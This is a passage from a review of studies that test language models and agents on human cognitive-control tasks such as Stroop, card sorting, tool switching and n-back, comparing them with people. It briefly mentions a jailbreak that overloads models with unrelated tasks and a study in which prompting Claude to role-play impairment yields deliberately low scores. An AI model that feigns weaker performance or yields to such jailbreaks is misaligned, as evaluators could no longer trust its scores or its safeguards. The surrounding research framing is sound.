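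In the text Stroop, the nine largest models had an interference effect only 4.3 points above the human one, with an interval from −3.1 to 14.2. Three of the nine showed more interference than people. These results do not show that language models in general are worse than people at the Stroop test. Nine models from six families are a small sample, however, and across all 54 models, Hou and colleagues found no reliable relationship between a model's size and its interference effect.

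A larger study of images found a clearer benefit of model size. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 vision-language models on 4,410 problems. The open models had between 1 billion and 110 billion parameters. Alongside Stroop and flanker tests, the researchers used more realistic conflicts, such as a photograph of a tennis racket with the word "skateboard" written over it. Another type of problem might pair a picture of a giraffe in the ocean with a question about the animal's natural habitat.

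Average accuracy fell from 85.2% on congruent problems to 56.7% on incongruent ones. It fell most, by about 43 to 45 points, on flanker problems and on conflicts over visual properties such as shape. Misleading words written over objects caused a drop of 20 to 24 points. The researchers also made harder "squared" problems, which add a second conflict to the first, for instance between a colour and a position. Accuracy on these fell from 63.4% to 29.7%.

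On the standard Stroop and flanker problems, larger models did about equally well with and without conflict, while smaller ones did much worse with conflict. On the squared problems, small models were at chance on both types of trial. Large models were above chance on congruent trials but below chance on incongruent ones, which means that they had learned enough for the distraction to mislead them. Accuracy below chance, like the near-zero scores on mixed lists, suggests that errors follow the distraction, as the second prediction requires. Progress therefore need not be smooth, since a model that improves from guessing to understanding part of a problem may at first get more incongruent trials wrong.

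Wang and colleagues compare this with people who must respond at a set moment. Given less than 200 milliseconds, people guess. With a little more time, they tend to follow the distraction, and after about 400 milliseconds they mostly overcome it. In this analogy, a model's parameter count corresponds to a person's thinking time, and human-like control emerges from training without any special mechanism. But a larger model is a different network, often trained on more or better data, not the same network with more time. Its smaller interference effect may come partly from better perception, which the worked example showed can reduce interference even when control stays the same. Unlike people with enough time, even the largest models did not fully recover on the squared problems.

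The averages also hide large differences among models. Luo (2025), an abstract describing similar tests, sorts models on the standard problems into those that perform at chance, those that are affected by conflict and those that are nearly perfect. On the squared problems, conflict still affected some of the strongest models, including GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues also asked models about different features of the same image, to test whether words are the stronger signal. When an image combined an object with a written label, 35 of 47 models were noticeably better at reading the label than at naming the object. Across all the models, the average scores were 82.0% for reading and 72.1% for naming. But for coloured words, 37 of 43 models were about equally good at reading the word and naming its colour. This differs from the pattern in people and in CLIP, and it is hard to reconcile with the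 idea that reading always dominates in these models. GPT-4o's bias towards reading in long lists may depend on the image containing many words.

People also get better at handling conflict as they meet more of it. They do better on an incongruent trial after another incongruent trial than after a congruent one, which is called conflict adaptation. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the effect's presence in such models as poorly understood. In the long lists of conflicting words, GPT-4o and Claude became less accurate as the number of conflicts grew, but the longer lists also gave them more items to track.

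### Do written reasoning and code count as control?

Nearly all of these results come from models that answered without first reasoning in writing. De Langis and colleagues tested the effect of written reasoning. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters got 63.8% of incongruent flanker trials right with reasoning switched off and 98.5% with it switched on, which is above the usual human range. Llama-3.1-8B got 47.1% right, and a version that learned to reason by training on outputs from another model, DeepSeek-R1, got 91.0%. The Qwen result is better evidence for the effect of reasoning because the two Llama versions also differ in their training.

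Congruent accuracy rose too, but by much less, from 91.7% to 99.4% for Qwen and from 94.4% to 97.7% for Llama. Reasoning therefore improved overall accuracy and also cut the interference effect, from 27.9 to 0.9 points in Qwen and from 47.3 to 6.7 in Llama.

To achieve this improvement, the models wrote hundreds and often thousands of tokens on a problem that people solve in less than half a second. They wrote just as much on congruent trials, where any letter in the string would have given the right answer. People put in extra effort when conflict appears, but these models seem to have applied the same laborious procedure every time. Reasoning helped much less with card sorting.

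A model can also write a short program that measures the colour of each word in an image. TechRadar reports that GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode can do the Stroop test flawlessly this way. Patel told Dolan that some models used code only some of the time, but that those that did use it tended to get everything right.

Patel rejects both reasoning and code as solutions because "any strategy that avoids suppressing prepotent word reading defeats the purpose" of the test. A person can also cheat, for example by blurring their vision until they can't read the words, but nobody would take the resulting score as a measure of inhibition. On this view, these methods hide a weakness in the underlying model that will matter more as goals become more complex.

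This is a reasonable point about measurement. A program that reads pixel values does not show whether a network can suppress a strong response by itself. Safety, though, depends on the behaviour of the whole system. Someone who lets a coding agent change only certain files has little reason to care whether it leaves the others alone through something like self-control or by running a script that checks every file name. People also use checklists or remove temptations in advance, and these methods are often more dependable than willpower.

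Reasoning is also closer to control than using code is. The program removes the word from the problem. A model that reasons about BBCBB still has to process the distracting letters, but it can first write that the middle letter is C. That sentence then becomes part of the text that determines its answer, much as the instruction supported the weaker response in the 1990 network. Patel counts talking through the answer as cheating even when a person does it, which seems too strict if control consists largely of keeping the goal active.

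The argument about the whole system also has a weakness, because it holds only if the system uses the helpful strategy when it needs to. A Stroop test makes the conflict obvious, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised one without being told. A harmful request presented as fiction may not look like a conflict at all, and an agent may not stop to check a restriction that first matters after six hours of work. Developers may also limit reasoning to save time and money, and the flanker results suggest how much that could reduce accuracy. The relevant score is therefore the one a model gets with the reasoning and tools it will have in use. The Qwen model's 98.5%, for example, does not show how well it would do with reasoning switched off.

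## Can models drop a rule that has stopped working?

Strong language models can drop an outdated rule about as well as people do, at least when they write out their reasoning first. Models that answer directly usually fail the card-sorting test. Some models fail because they never find a rule, not because they keep using an old one, so the type of error matters as much as the score.

### One run of the test

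In a text version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, four reference cards stay on display: one red circle, two green triangles, three blue crosses and four yellow stars. Suppose the hidden rule is colour and the first card to sort shows two blue stars. It matches the crosses in colour, the yellow stars in shape and the triangles in number. The player tries shape and is told this is wrong, tries number on the next card, which is also wrong, and then tries colour, which is right. The player keeps sorting by colour for the next ten cards or so.

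The rule then changes to shape without notice. The next card shows three red triangles, and the player matches it to the red circle, following the old colour rule. This is a perseverative error, but nobody could have avoided it, so the player's next choices are more informative. A player who keeps choosing by colour, despite hearing "wrong" each time, has failed to shift. A player who tries number instead has made a sensible guess that happens to be wrong. A third player might find the new rule, get several cards right and then stop following it, which psychologists call a failure to maintain set. If the errors are scattered over all the features from the start, the player probably never found the rule.

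Even an ideal player makes one perseverative error each time the rule changes. The player must then choose between the two remaining features, and will guess wrong half the time. Perseverative errors should therefore outnumber other errors by about two to one in nearly perfect play. A high proportion of them does not by itself indicate inflexibility, and their number matters more.

Scores should also be compared with a baseline. If each card matches a different reference card on each feature, picking one of the four reference cards at random gives 25% correct, and sorting every card by colour gives about a third. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* cites a 2024 experiment by Kennedy and Nowak in which GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 25.1%, and attributes this to a failure to switch from the previous strategy. Random choices could produce the same score, so the score alone is not enough to establish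 that the model failed to switch.

### Low scores, but two different kinds of error

De Langis and colleagues (2026) gave 102 cards to sort to the six text models that had taken their flanker test, and also tested two vision-language models. The sorting rule changed every 10 to 15 cards. With instructions adapted from those given to people, the text models got between 12% and 32% right, and the vision-language models got 34% and 41%. Healthy adults in an earlier study got about 77%. Five of the six text models scored between 30% and 32%, slightly less than they would have scored by sorting every card by colour.

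Few of the models' errors were perseverative, meaning that they followed the old rule. Perseverative errors made up 2% to 9% of the models' answers, and other errors made up 52% to 81%. For the adults, the figures were 12% and 9%. The researchers' explanation is that the models never learned a rule well enough to keep following it after it changed. In some models, accuracy rose slightly over the first few cards under a new rule and then dropped sharply, as if the model had picked up the rule and then failed to keep using it.

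Another set of instructions told the models to repeat the last rule after a correct answer, choose a different one after an error and ignore older feedback. A model that followed this advice would make about two errors per rule change, for a score of roughly 84%. Llama-3.1-70B improved from 31% to 50% and Qwen2-72B from 32% to 48%, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 31% to 28%. The best result with any instructions was 52%. The models failed to carry out a simple procedure they had been given, so their low scores cannot be due only to not knowing how to approach the test.

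In the 2025 version of the study, de Langis and colleagues reported a very different mix of errors. The same six text models got 27% to 44% of the cards right and followed the previous rule on 31% to 50% of them. Other errors made up only 6% to 36% of answers. Qwen2-7B followed either the current rule or the previous one on 94% of the cards, which random guessing cannot explain. On its own, this version would be good evidence of weak set shifting.

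Both versions used 102 cards, changed the rule after 10 to 15 of them, and had these models answer without written reasoning. They differed most visibly in their instructions. The 2025 instructions included a worked example of each rule and limited the answer to an option number. The human-style 2026 instructions gave less detail about how to play, but required the model to name the feature it was using as well as the option. Naming the feature left a written record of each rule the model tried, which might make it easier to abandon one that had failed.

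The 2025 instructions, at least as printed in the appendix, also contained a mistake. The example of sorting by number matches two yellow triangles to four green triangles, which have the same shape but not the same number. A model that learned from this example would have started with a wrong idea of one of the three rules.

Wording may not explain the whole reversal. The 2026 instructions that explained the strategy also asked for just an option number and gave three examples, this time correct ones, yet perseverative errors stayed at 10% or below. A model choosing at random among the four reference cards would make more of these errors, because it would pick the old rule's card on about a fifth of all trials. The 2026 scoring may have been stricter, or many answers may have been in a form that counted as an error without matching any rule. For each of the six models, the two versions also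 give the same correlation between accuracy and conversation length (from −.28 to −.51), even though the accuracy scores differ. Some of the 2026 results may therefore come from the earlier experiment.

These models scored low in both versions, so it is fairly safe to say that they sort cards badly when they answer directly. But the type of error changed so much that a researcher would have diagnosed perseveration from the first version alone and an inability to learn the rule from the second alone.

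Written reasoning had mixed effects in the 2026 study. With human-style instructions, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 14%, compared with 31% for the ordinary version. With the other instructions, the two scored about the same. Qwen3-8B, using written reasoning, scored 47% with the human-style instructions, 53% when the instructions explained the strategy, and 22% when the same advice was organized under headings. Qwen2-7B, the comparison model, scored 30%, 39% and 30%. Because Qwen2-7B is an older model, some of the improvement may have nothing to do with reasoning.

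The written reasoning often ran past a limit of 30,000 tokens or described cards that did not exist. In one case, Qwen3-8B had been told to keep any rule that worked, yet it noted that its last answer had been correct and then wrote, "But maybe the rule changed?" Doubting a successful rule also lowers the score, but it is the opposite of perseveration.

### Models that match people

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 64 cards, changing the rule after ten correct answers in a row. Each model took the test ten times in each of four conditions, with the cards either shown as pictures or described in text, and the model either answering directly or reasoning first.

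The models completed an average of 0.1 to 0.5 rules when they answered directly and 4.6 to 5.0 when they reasoned about written descriptions, compared with 4.73 for 30 healthy people. With reasoning, Claude completed five rules in every run. To check whether the models were recalling a famous test, the researchers disguised it as a task about alien star systems, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers. The results followed the same pattern.

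The next table compares this study with the two by de Langis and colleagues, using one model from each team. The figures for Claude and the people tested alongside it are the average number of errors divided by 64. The studies used different decks and schedules, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Who sorted the cards | Correct | Followed the old rule | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
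| Qwen2-72B, 2025 instructions | 40% | 43% | 17% |
| Qwen2-72B, 2026 human-style instructions | 32% | 8% | 60% |
| Healthy adults, published norms | 77% | 12% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answering directly | 39% | 25% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning first | 87% | 10% | 3% |
| People tested alongside Claude | 85% | 11% | 4% |

With reasoning, Claude's perseverative errors fell to 6.3 per run. The rule changed five times, so most of these were the unavoidable first errors after a change.

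The figures for direct answers combine runs in which the model completed a rule with runs in which it never did. A model can make perseverative errors only after it has completed a rule, because until then there is no old rule to follow. The published averages imply that, with written descriptions, Claude completed a single rule in five of its ten runs, Gemini in four and GPT-4o in three. Dividing the perseverative errors among those runs gives about 32 per run for Claude, 25 for Gemini and 39 for GPT-4o. The models had 45 to 52 cards left after completing the first rule, so they kept applying it to between 56% and 74% of them.

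This is the clearest sign of perseveration in the card-sorting results, though it rests on just 12 runs. It also shows how averaging across runs can hide the failure that the theory predicts. If a model gets stuck on an old rule in half its runs and guesses in the other half, its errors will look mostly scattered on average.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also compared models directly with people in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They gave five models and 120 people a 64-round version of the test, in which the rule changed after eight correct answers in a row. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did significantly better than the people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the people. The general pattern of GPT-4o's choices stayed the same across 15 variations of the test, including different stories and different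 degrees of randomness in its answers.

The four models that beat people made more perseverative errors than other errors, whereas people and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer. The four models' pattern is what nearly ideal play should look like, not a sign of weakness. Li and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of learning to the choices and found that these four responded more strongly than people to both success and failure, so they were quicker to keep a rule that worked and to drop one that did not.

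*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a third favourable result. It used a benchmark called NeuroCognition to test ten models that reason before answering, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model completes a rule by getting five cards right in a row. Its score for that rule is five divided by the number of cards it needed, so six cards gives 0.83 and ten gives 0.50. A rule it never completes scores zero.

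Eleven people averaged 0.78 when they had to remember their earlier choices, and 0.84 when they could see the full history, as models can. The best models reached the human range. Models did better on card sorting than on the benchmark's other two kinds of test, even though a harder version of card sorting added background colour as a fourth possible rule.

Weaker models had more trouble with pictures, and most of their errors came after they had found the right rule. Some drifted away from it, while others returned to a rule that feedback had excluded. Haznitrama and colleagues count any such return as perseverative, even if the rule was not the most recent one, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from the other studies. When the software added notes restating the current guess and recent feedback, scores on the hardest picture version tended to rise, but the increase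 was just short of statistical significance (p = .052).

### Why the results conflict

Written reasoning is the best-supported explanation for the difference, because Hao and colleagues varied it while keeping the models and cards the same. Claude completed an average of five rules when it reasoned in writing, up from half a rule when it didn't. Once a model has written "colour was wrong, so I'll try shape", it no longer has to infer its current hypothesis from a growing list of cards, choices and feedback.

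But reasoning helps only if the model does it competently, and the amount it writes matters less than whether it keeps an accurate record of the rules already tried. The two reasoning models that De Langis and colleagues tested on card sorting had about 8 billion parameters, and both often lost track of the cards. The models that reached the human level were leading commercial systems of their time.

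In the 2025 version of their study, de Langis and colleagues argue against letting models reason in writing, because people respond in about a second, with little conscious thought. This argument is stronger for the flanker test than for card sorting. A person who has to discover a hidden rule also forms a hypothesis, tests it and changes it after an error, so a model that reasons in writing still uses the ability the test is meant to measure.

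Instructions had a large effect too. Hao and colleagues normally told the models that the rule would depend on colour, shape or number alone, and that it would never combine them. When they left out the statement about combinations, the average number of completed rules fell from 4.8 to 2.6 for Gemini and from 4.6 to 3.5 for GPT-4o, but hardly changed for Claude. A model that still considers combinations possible has many more hypotheses to test, so part of its lower score reflects uncertainty about the task. The human-style instructions that de Langis and colleagues used specified less about which rules were possible.

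In another experiment, Hao and colleagues told the models to act as if they had particular impairments. Claude's average dropped from 5.0 rules to 1.5 when it played someone with poor inhibition, and to 3.2 when it played someone with poor goal maintenance. The researchers acknowledge that this role-play may reflect stereotypes of patients. Even so, a prompt can easily produce an "impaired" score in a model that can do the task.

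The schedule of rule changes may also have made a difference. Hao and colleagues changed the rule only after ten correct answers in a row, so a model that had not found the rule could keep looking. De Langis and colleagues changed it after 10 to 15 cards no matter how well the model was doing, so the rule could change just before a slow learner found it. This can't explain the whole gap, though, because models that answered directly did badly even with the more forgiving schedule.

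Differences in model ability cannot fully explain the results either. Li and colleagues used the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as Hao and colleagues, and the model outperformed people even though its prompts gave no specific instructions on how to use the feedback. Each prompt did list the model's past choices and their results, which may have partly substituted for written reasoning. The model may also have reasoned briefly by default. A claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet can or cannot shift rules is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompt.

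Misreading pictures probably also accounts for some of GPT-4o's apparent inflexibility. The model almost always counted the five cards on display as six, and it sometimes misread the number of symbols. A model that misreads a card can apply the right rule, choose the wrong match and be told it is wrong, which gives it good reason to abandon a correct rule. With reasoning switched on, GPT-4o completed 4.6 rules from written descriptions but only 2.5 from pictures.

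### When a tool stops working

Agents face a practical version of the same problem when a tool they have been using stops working. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three groups of five calendar tools, all meant to find a meeting time. Only one group worked at any moment, and tools in the other two returned a bare failure message. The tools' names and descriptions did not indicate which group was working.

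Each run had 90 requests. Group A worked for the first 15 and group B for the next 25. After request 40, the run split into three copies. Group A worked again in the first, group B kept working in the second, and group C worked for the first time in the third. Each copy split again after request 65. The copies where nothing changed show how the agent would have behaved without a shift.

The main measure is set-shifting accuracy. After each scheduled point of change, it takes the share of the agent's calls to the three groups that went to the one that worked. It then multiplies these shares:

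set-shifting accuracy = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

An agent that sends 80% of its calls to the right group after the first change and 50% after the second scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The product is high only if the agent adapts every time. It also falls as the number of periods grows, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same, so comparisons are fair only between agents tested on the same schedule.

When the working group went from A to B to C, GPT-5.5 scored 0.14. It sent about half its calls to B before the change to C, but only a quarter to C afterward. It still completed 87% of the requests after that change. A request counted as complete if the agent called at least one working tool and any supporting tools it needed, and took no forbidden action. Extra calls to broken tools did not affect this. GPT-5.5 called tools from all three groups on about half of these requests, so it usually reached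 the working group but also wasted calls on the others.

GPT-5.5's low score reflects a habit of hedging more than a problem with shifting. It sent 52% of its calls to the working group when the tools switched back to A, and also 52% in the copies without a second change, where B stayed reliable. A person taking the card-sorting test can choose only one card at a time, but an agent can try several tools and keep whichever result is useful. This takes extra time and money but also protects against failures.

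DeepSeek V4 Pro behaved more like a person who perseverates. It scored 0.82 when B kept working, but 0.41 after a return to A and 0.38 after the change to C. In 12 of its 16 runs, it had settled firmly on B before the change to C. Whenever it missed the working group after that change, it went back to B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in 93% of its misses. MiMo-V2.5 also missed C often, but it had settled on B in only two of 16 runs. It had trouble forming a routine at all, much like the models that scattered their errors in the card test.

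Some DeepSeek runs never left group A, even after the working group had changed to B and then to C. In one, the agent tried two tools from A, noted "All failed" and took a meeting time from a time-zone tool instead. It then drafted the email and did much the same for the next 24 requests. In a follow-up with four DeepSeek runs, a more informative error message, which described the tool as temporarily unavailable, left the average score about the same.

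Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded, switch groups immediately after a failure, and avoid mixing groups. The table gives the average score over all schedules and how often the agent missed the working group after a change to a group that had never worked before.

| Agent | Usual score | Score with instruction | Missed the new group: usual | Missed the new group: with instruction |
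|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

The two agents that improved were also the stronger ones on a general index of ability. Much of GPT-5.5's gain probably came from the advice against mixing groups, because it had usually reached the working group already. DeepSeek's gain looks more like a real improvement in shifting. The instruction hardly helped the two weaker agents, just as advice about strategy did little for Llama-3.1-8B in the card test. A prompt can evidently bring out an ability to shift that a model does not use by default, but only if the model can follow the advice consistently.

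The wording of the tools' descriptions also mattered. In two other settings, Ye presented the groups either as parts of one service or as rival providers. GPT-5.5 called all five groups of cloud-storage tools when they seemed to complement one another, but an average of 1.15 when they seemed to compete. Calling all five was reasonable if each might return different information, so a low score there could reflect a misleading description rather than an inability to drop a habit.

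### How well the fourth prediction holds

The fourth prediction was that errors after a rule change would follow the old rule, and would do so more often after a longer run of correct answers. The first part holds for some models under some conditions. It fits the runs in which Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o learned one rule without written reasoning and then kept applying it, and the DeepSeek and Gemini agents that went back to a broken group of tools. It does not fit models that never found a rule, or GPT-5.5, which kept making extra calls even when nothing had changed. It also does not fit the best reasoning models, which make few errors beyond the unavoidable ones.

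A low score on a shifting test is therefore poor evidence for the theory unless the model had first learned the old rule. The most useful analyses check this, as Ye did by looking at the last five requests before group C took over. Many of the other published averages combine runs where the model kept following the old rule with runs where it never learned that rule, which makes perseveration look rarer than it is among models that did learn it.

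None of these studies properly tests the second part of the prediction. The experiments changed the rule after five, eight or ten correct answers, but they also used different models, prompts and cards. A direct test would let the same model apply a rule successfully for 5, 20 or 100 cards before changing the rule, and then count the errors that matched the old one. It would also need control runs of the same length with no established rule, because a longer conversation might lower accuracy for other reasons.

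## Do models run short of working memory, or of control over it?

The language models tested so far seem to lack control more than storage. They can copy a long list exactly, but they make many mistakes when they have to pick one item from several similar ones or keep track of which item is current. Some weaker models fail more simply, by carrying out a different task from the one in the instructions.

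The text in a language model's context window does not fade, so lack of storage cannot explain a model's errors unless the text is too long for the window. But working memory also involves finding the right item, ignoring the others and replacing an old item with a new one, and a model could be bad at all of this with every word still available. The same question of storage or control arises when a model ignores an instruction from early in a long conversation, and de Langis and colleagues cite a jailbreak that overloads models with unrelated tasks as a possible sign of limited working memory.

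### Long lists, forwards and backwards

De Langis and colleagues (2026) gave span and n-back tests to the six text models that had taken their flanker and card-sorting tests. In the reading span test, the model judges whether sentences make sense and later recalls the word that followed each sentence. The table gives the range of the six models' scores and rough estimates for people.

| Test | Six models | People |
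|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits in order | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | 0% |
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | 66–98% | 48% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |

Even the models that struggled to reverse 15 digits were tested far beyond the usual human span of five. A model that can repeat 50 digits in order has access to all of them, so its trouble with 15 must come from the reversing. Lack of practice may be part of the reason, since ordinary text often repeats a sequence in the same order but rarely backwards.

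Hou and colleagues found the same contrast at lengths that people can handle. The 54 models they tested repeated nine digits correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. But the models reversed three digits correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Some of the models were very small, and the contrast was much weaker in the nine largest. Hou and colleagues warn against treating any of these scores as a measure of capacity, because the digits stay visible to the model throughout.

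The two studies' results differ on operation span. In CogBattery, models recalled 58% of the letters and people 76%. But the 33 models that could recall lists of three letters did not differ reliably from people, so the models' low average came largely from those that failed even the short lists.

Written reasoning did not reliably improve scores on span tests. It raised some low scores on reversed digits but not on the reading span test, and it often repeated itself without reaching an answer.

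### Which task is the model doing?

The n-back test removes most of the models' advantage because the relevant letter changes at every step. The percentages in the table may overstate what some models can do. In a widely used set of sequences, 8 of every 24 letters are matches, so always answering "no match" would score 67%. If de Langis and colleagues used a similar mix, several of their models did little better than that on 3-back.

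Hou and colleagues avoided this problem by counting different types of error separately. A lure is a letter that repeats one at a nearby but wrong position, such as three places back in a 2-back test. People and models both accepted lures as matches more often than ordinary non-matching letters. But the models accepted 32.8% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7.1% for people, an excess of 25.7 points (95% interval: 15.9 to 34.1). Larger size did not reduce the excess, which was 35.1 points among the nine largest models, although the interval was very wide (9.5 to 64.4).

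Leaving out the 16 models that gave the same answer almost every time only reduces the excess to 23.8 points, so they explain little of it. Interference from neighbouring letters is not an obvious explanation either, because ordinary letters have no nearby duplicate in the sequence. A model might make these errors if it tended to answer "match", or if it accepted any letter it had seen before. When matches and non-matches counted equally, only three of the 54 models reached 80% accuracy, and those were the three that reasoned in writing.

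An earlier study concluded from GPT-3.5's falling scores that its working memory could hold about three items. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) suspected that some models had misunderstood the test. To see which task each model was performing, they had it name the letter it was comparing with the current one, for example "a and k are different".

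All eight models tested were perfect at 1-back. On 2-back, the four weakest named the correct letter at most 15% of the time. The weakest, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model, almost always named the letter one place back, despite instructions and a full worked example. It could not get two answers in a row right even after ten short practice sequences with feedback. If a person made such consistent errors, an experimenter would explain the task again before concluding anything about memory.

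Gemma 2 27B failed differently. It began with the correct task, but halfway through the sequence it was naming the letter one place back (1-back) more often than the letter two places back. When Hu and Lewis inserted 1-back answers into its answer history, it became more likely to keep giving them. This looks like weak goal maintenance, but the model may simply have been continuing the pattern in its earlier answers.

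The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time on 2-back and 93% on 3-back. On 10-back it scored 57%, or 72% after worked examples that built up from 1-back. Its accuracy fell with distance, so it had some limit, but that limit was not three items. The same model scored only 82% on the 2-back test used by de Langis and colleagues. Writing down the letter probably made the comparison easier, much as written reasoning did in the flanker test.

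### Old values that intrude

Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for failures on a much simpler task, which is to report the latest value of something that has changed. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted it from research on proactive interference, the tendency of older memories to get in the way of newer ones. A short version might look like this:

tools: plunger; landform: plain; tools: ruler; landform: valley; tools: hammer; landform: dune

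The current values are "hammer" and "dune". A model that answers "ruler" has kept the list but given a value that was correct earlier. Psychologists call this error an intrusion.

In the full experiment, 46 categories each received between 3 and 400 values in a shuffled stream, and the model had to report the last value of every category. Accuracy fell in a roughly log-linear way:

accuracy ≈ a − b × log(number of values per category)

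This means that accuracy falls by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of values doubles. Wang and Sun's project website gives the example of GPT-4.1, whose accuracy was 100% at two values per category, 82% at 12 and 25% at 400. There are about five doublings between 12 and 400, so accuracy fell by an average of roughly 11 points per doubling.

With few updates, the wrong answers were usually values from just before the latest one. With more updates, they came from further back, and at the highest numbers of updates, many models gave either one of the first few values or a word that had never appeared.

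Wang and Sun describe people as highly accurate at this task, and cite research in which people's recall levels off as outdated items accumulate. The fair comparison is with someone who can reread the list. Nobody could recite all 46 final values after hearing 18,400 updates once, but a patient reader could find them in the list.

Accuracy also depends on how many categories the model has to track, not only on the length of the stream. In another experiment, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length, with at least 125 values for every category, and changed only the number of categories. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two categories but less than 5% of the time with 46. This result also complicates the explanation based on old values, because each of the two categories had as many outdated values as before, and they did almost no harm. Wang and Sun interpret the difficulty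 of tracking many categories at once as competition for a limited resource.

The order of the updates also affected accuracy. When all the updates to one category came together, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain number of updates and then collapsed. Longer values were harder too. When each value was ten words joined together, every model scored below 40%, even with only 20 updates per category.

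### Telling a model to forget

People can deliberately set aside information when someone tells them it no longer matters. Wang and Sun tested whether models can do the same by inserting a sentence such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" late in the stream. At 100 updates, this improved accuracy by less than ten points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini less accurate. Many of the remaining errors were values from just before the instruction, as if the sentence had drawn attention to the items it was supposed to remove.

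Asking models to work out where the answer would be didn't help either. They correctly said it was at the end, but still gave old values. They evidently understood the task, so this failure differs from that of the weak models on 2-back.

Wang and Sun got much better results by inserting a fake conversational break: a question about the current values, an invented reply, and a new user message introducing the remaining updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. The break may have had more influence than a plain instruction because training data contains many conversations in which a question is answered and the next message begins something new. Performance still declined with more updates, and the method would not help in a task that still needed some of the older values.

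Reasoning models did no better in most comparisons, although many of these tests stopped at about 100 updates because the models ran out of room for their reasoning. In a later version of the paper, Wang and Sun report the same decline in reasoning models with an unlimited reasoning budget.

More recent models still show the effect, but to very different degrees. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested 39 models on similar streams and asked for either the first or the latest value. Average accuracy for the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. Accuracy for the first value was still 96% with 50 values but fell to 25% with 300. Every model was more accurate overall on first values than on latest ones. People usually show the reverse in comparable experiments, since new information disrupts old memories more than old memories disrupt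 new ones.

Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's results into a score with a maximum of about 188. For latest values, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170, GPT-5 scored 99 and the reasoning model o1 scored 22. Claude's result suggests that severe interference is not inevitable in a transformer. The individual scores are somewhat doubtful, however, because five models from three companies have the same score for first values, and GPT-5 ties with o1 even though GPT-5 got 38% right at 300 values and o1 got 100%. The finding that old values intrude is better supported, because it matches the earlier study and because 56% of the errors on latest values were earlier values from the correct category. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and an agent that can run code could find the latest values with a short script.

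### Does attention spread too thin?

An early explanation for these limits came from the n-back task. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, trained small transformers on it. Their attention weights were at first spread almost evenly over the sequence. With training, the weights concentrated on the letter *n* places back, but they stayed more spread out when *n* was larger. Gong and Zhang suggested that this spread might cause the drop in performance.

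The same idea can be applied to overwritten values with a small calculation, using invented numbers. Suppose a head gives the latest value a score of 3 and each old value a score of 0. Softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to each score and divides by the total. Since e³ is about 20, the latest value gets 20 times as much weight as any single old one. With K old values, its share is:

weight on the latest value = 20 / (20 + K)

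| Old values | Weight on the latest value | Weight on all old values together | Score needed to keep 90% on the latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 67% | 33% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 17% | 83% | 6.8 |
| 399 | 5% | 95% | 8.2 |

The head still distinguishes the latest value from the old ones as well as before. The old values together outweigh the latest one only because there are so many of them. The last column shows that a moderately higher score for the latest value would fix this, since the score needs to rise by only 2.3 for each tenfold increase in old values. A model that has learned to separate current values from outdated ones clearly enough should therefore handle long streams.

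A model can still answer correctly when the latest value has a small weight. Even with 399 old values, the latest one contributes 20 times as much to the average as any other. If the old values all differ, later layers might be able to pick out the largest contribution. The old values do the most damage when their combined effect resembles a different answer or hides the correct one.

Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, accepts the spreading explanation and proposes adding a small network that learns to recognise outdated entries and reduce their attention weights. A tiny transformer with this addition was right 97% of the time at an interference depth of 10, while five alternatives, including ordinary attention, stayed below 18%. But the alternatives stayed below 18% at every level tested, even the easiest, so the comparison may reveal little about large models, which handle a few updates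 almost perfectly.

### Finding the item and still misreading it

Stronger evidence comes from *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026), which looked inside models as they made mistakes. It tested the spreading explanation, which Gong had helped to propose two years earlier, against the alternative that attention finds the right letter but traces of other letters then interfere with the decision. The study covered 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters.

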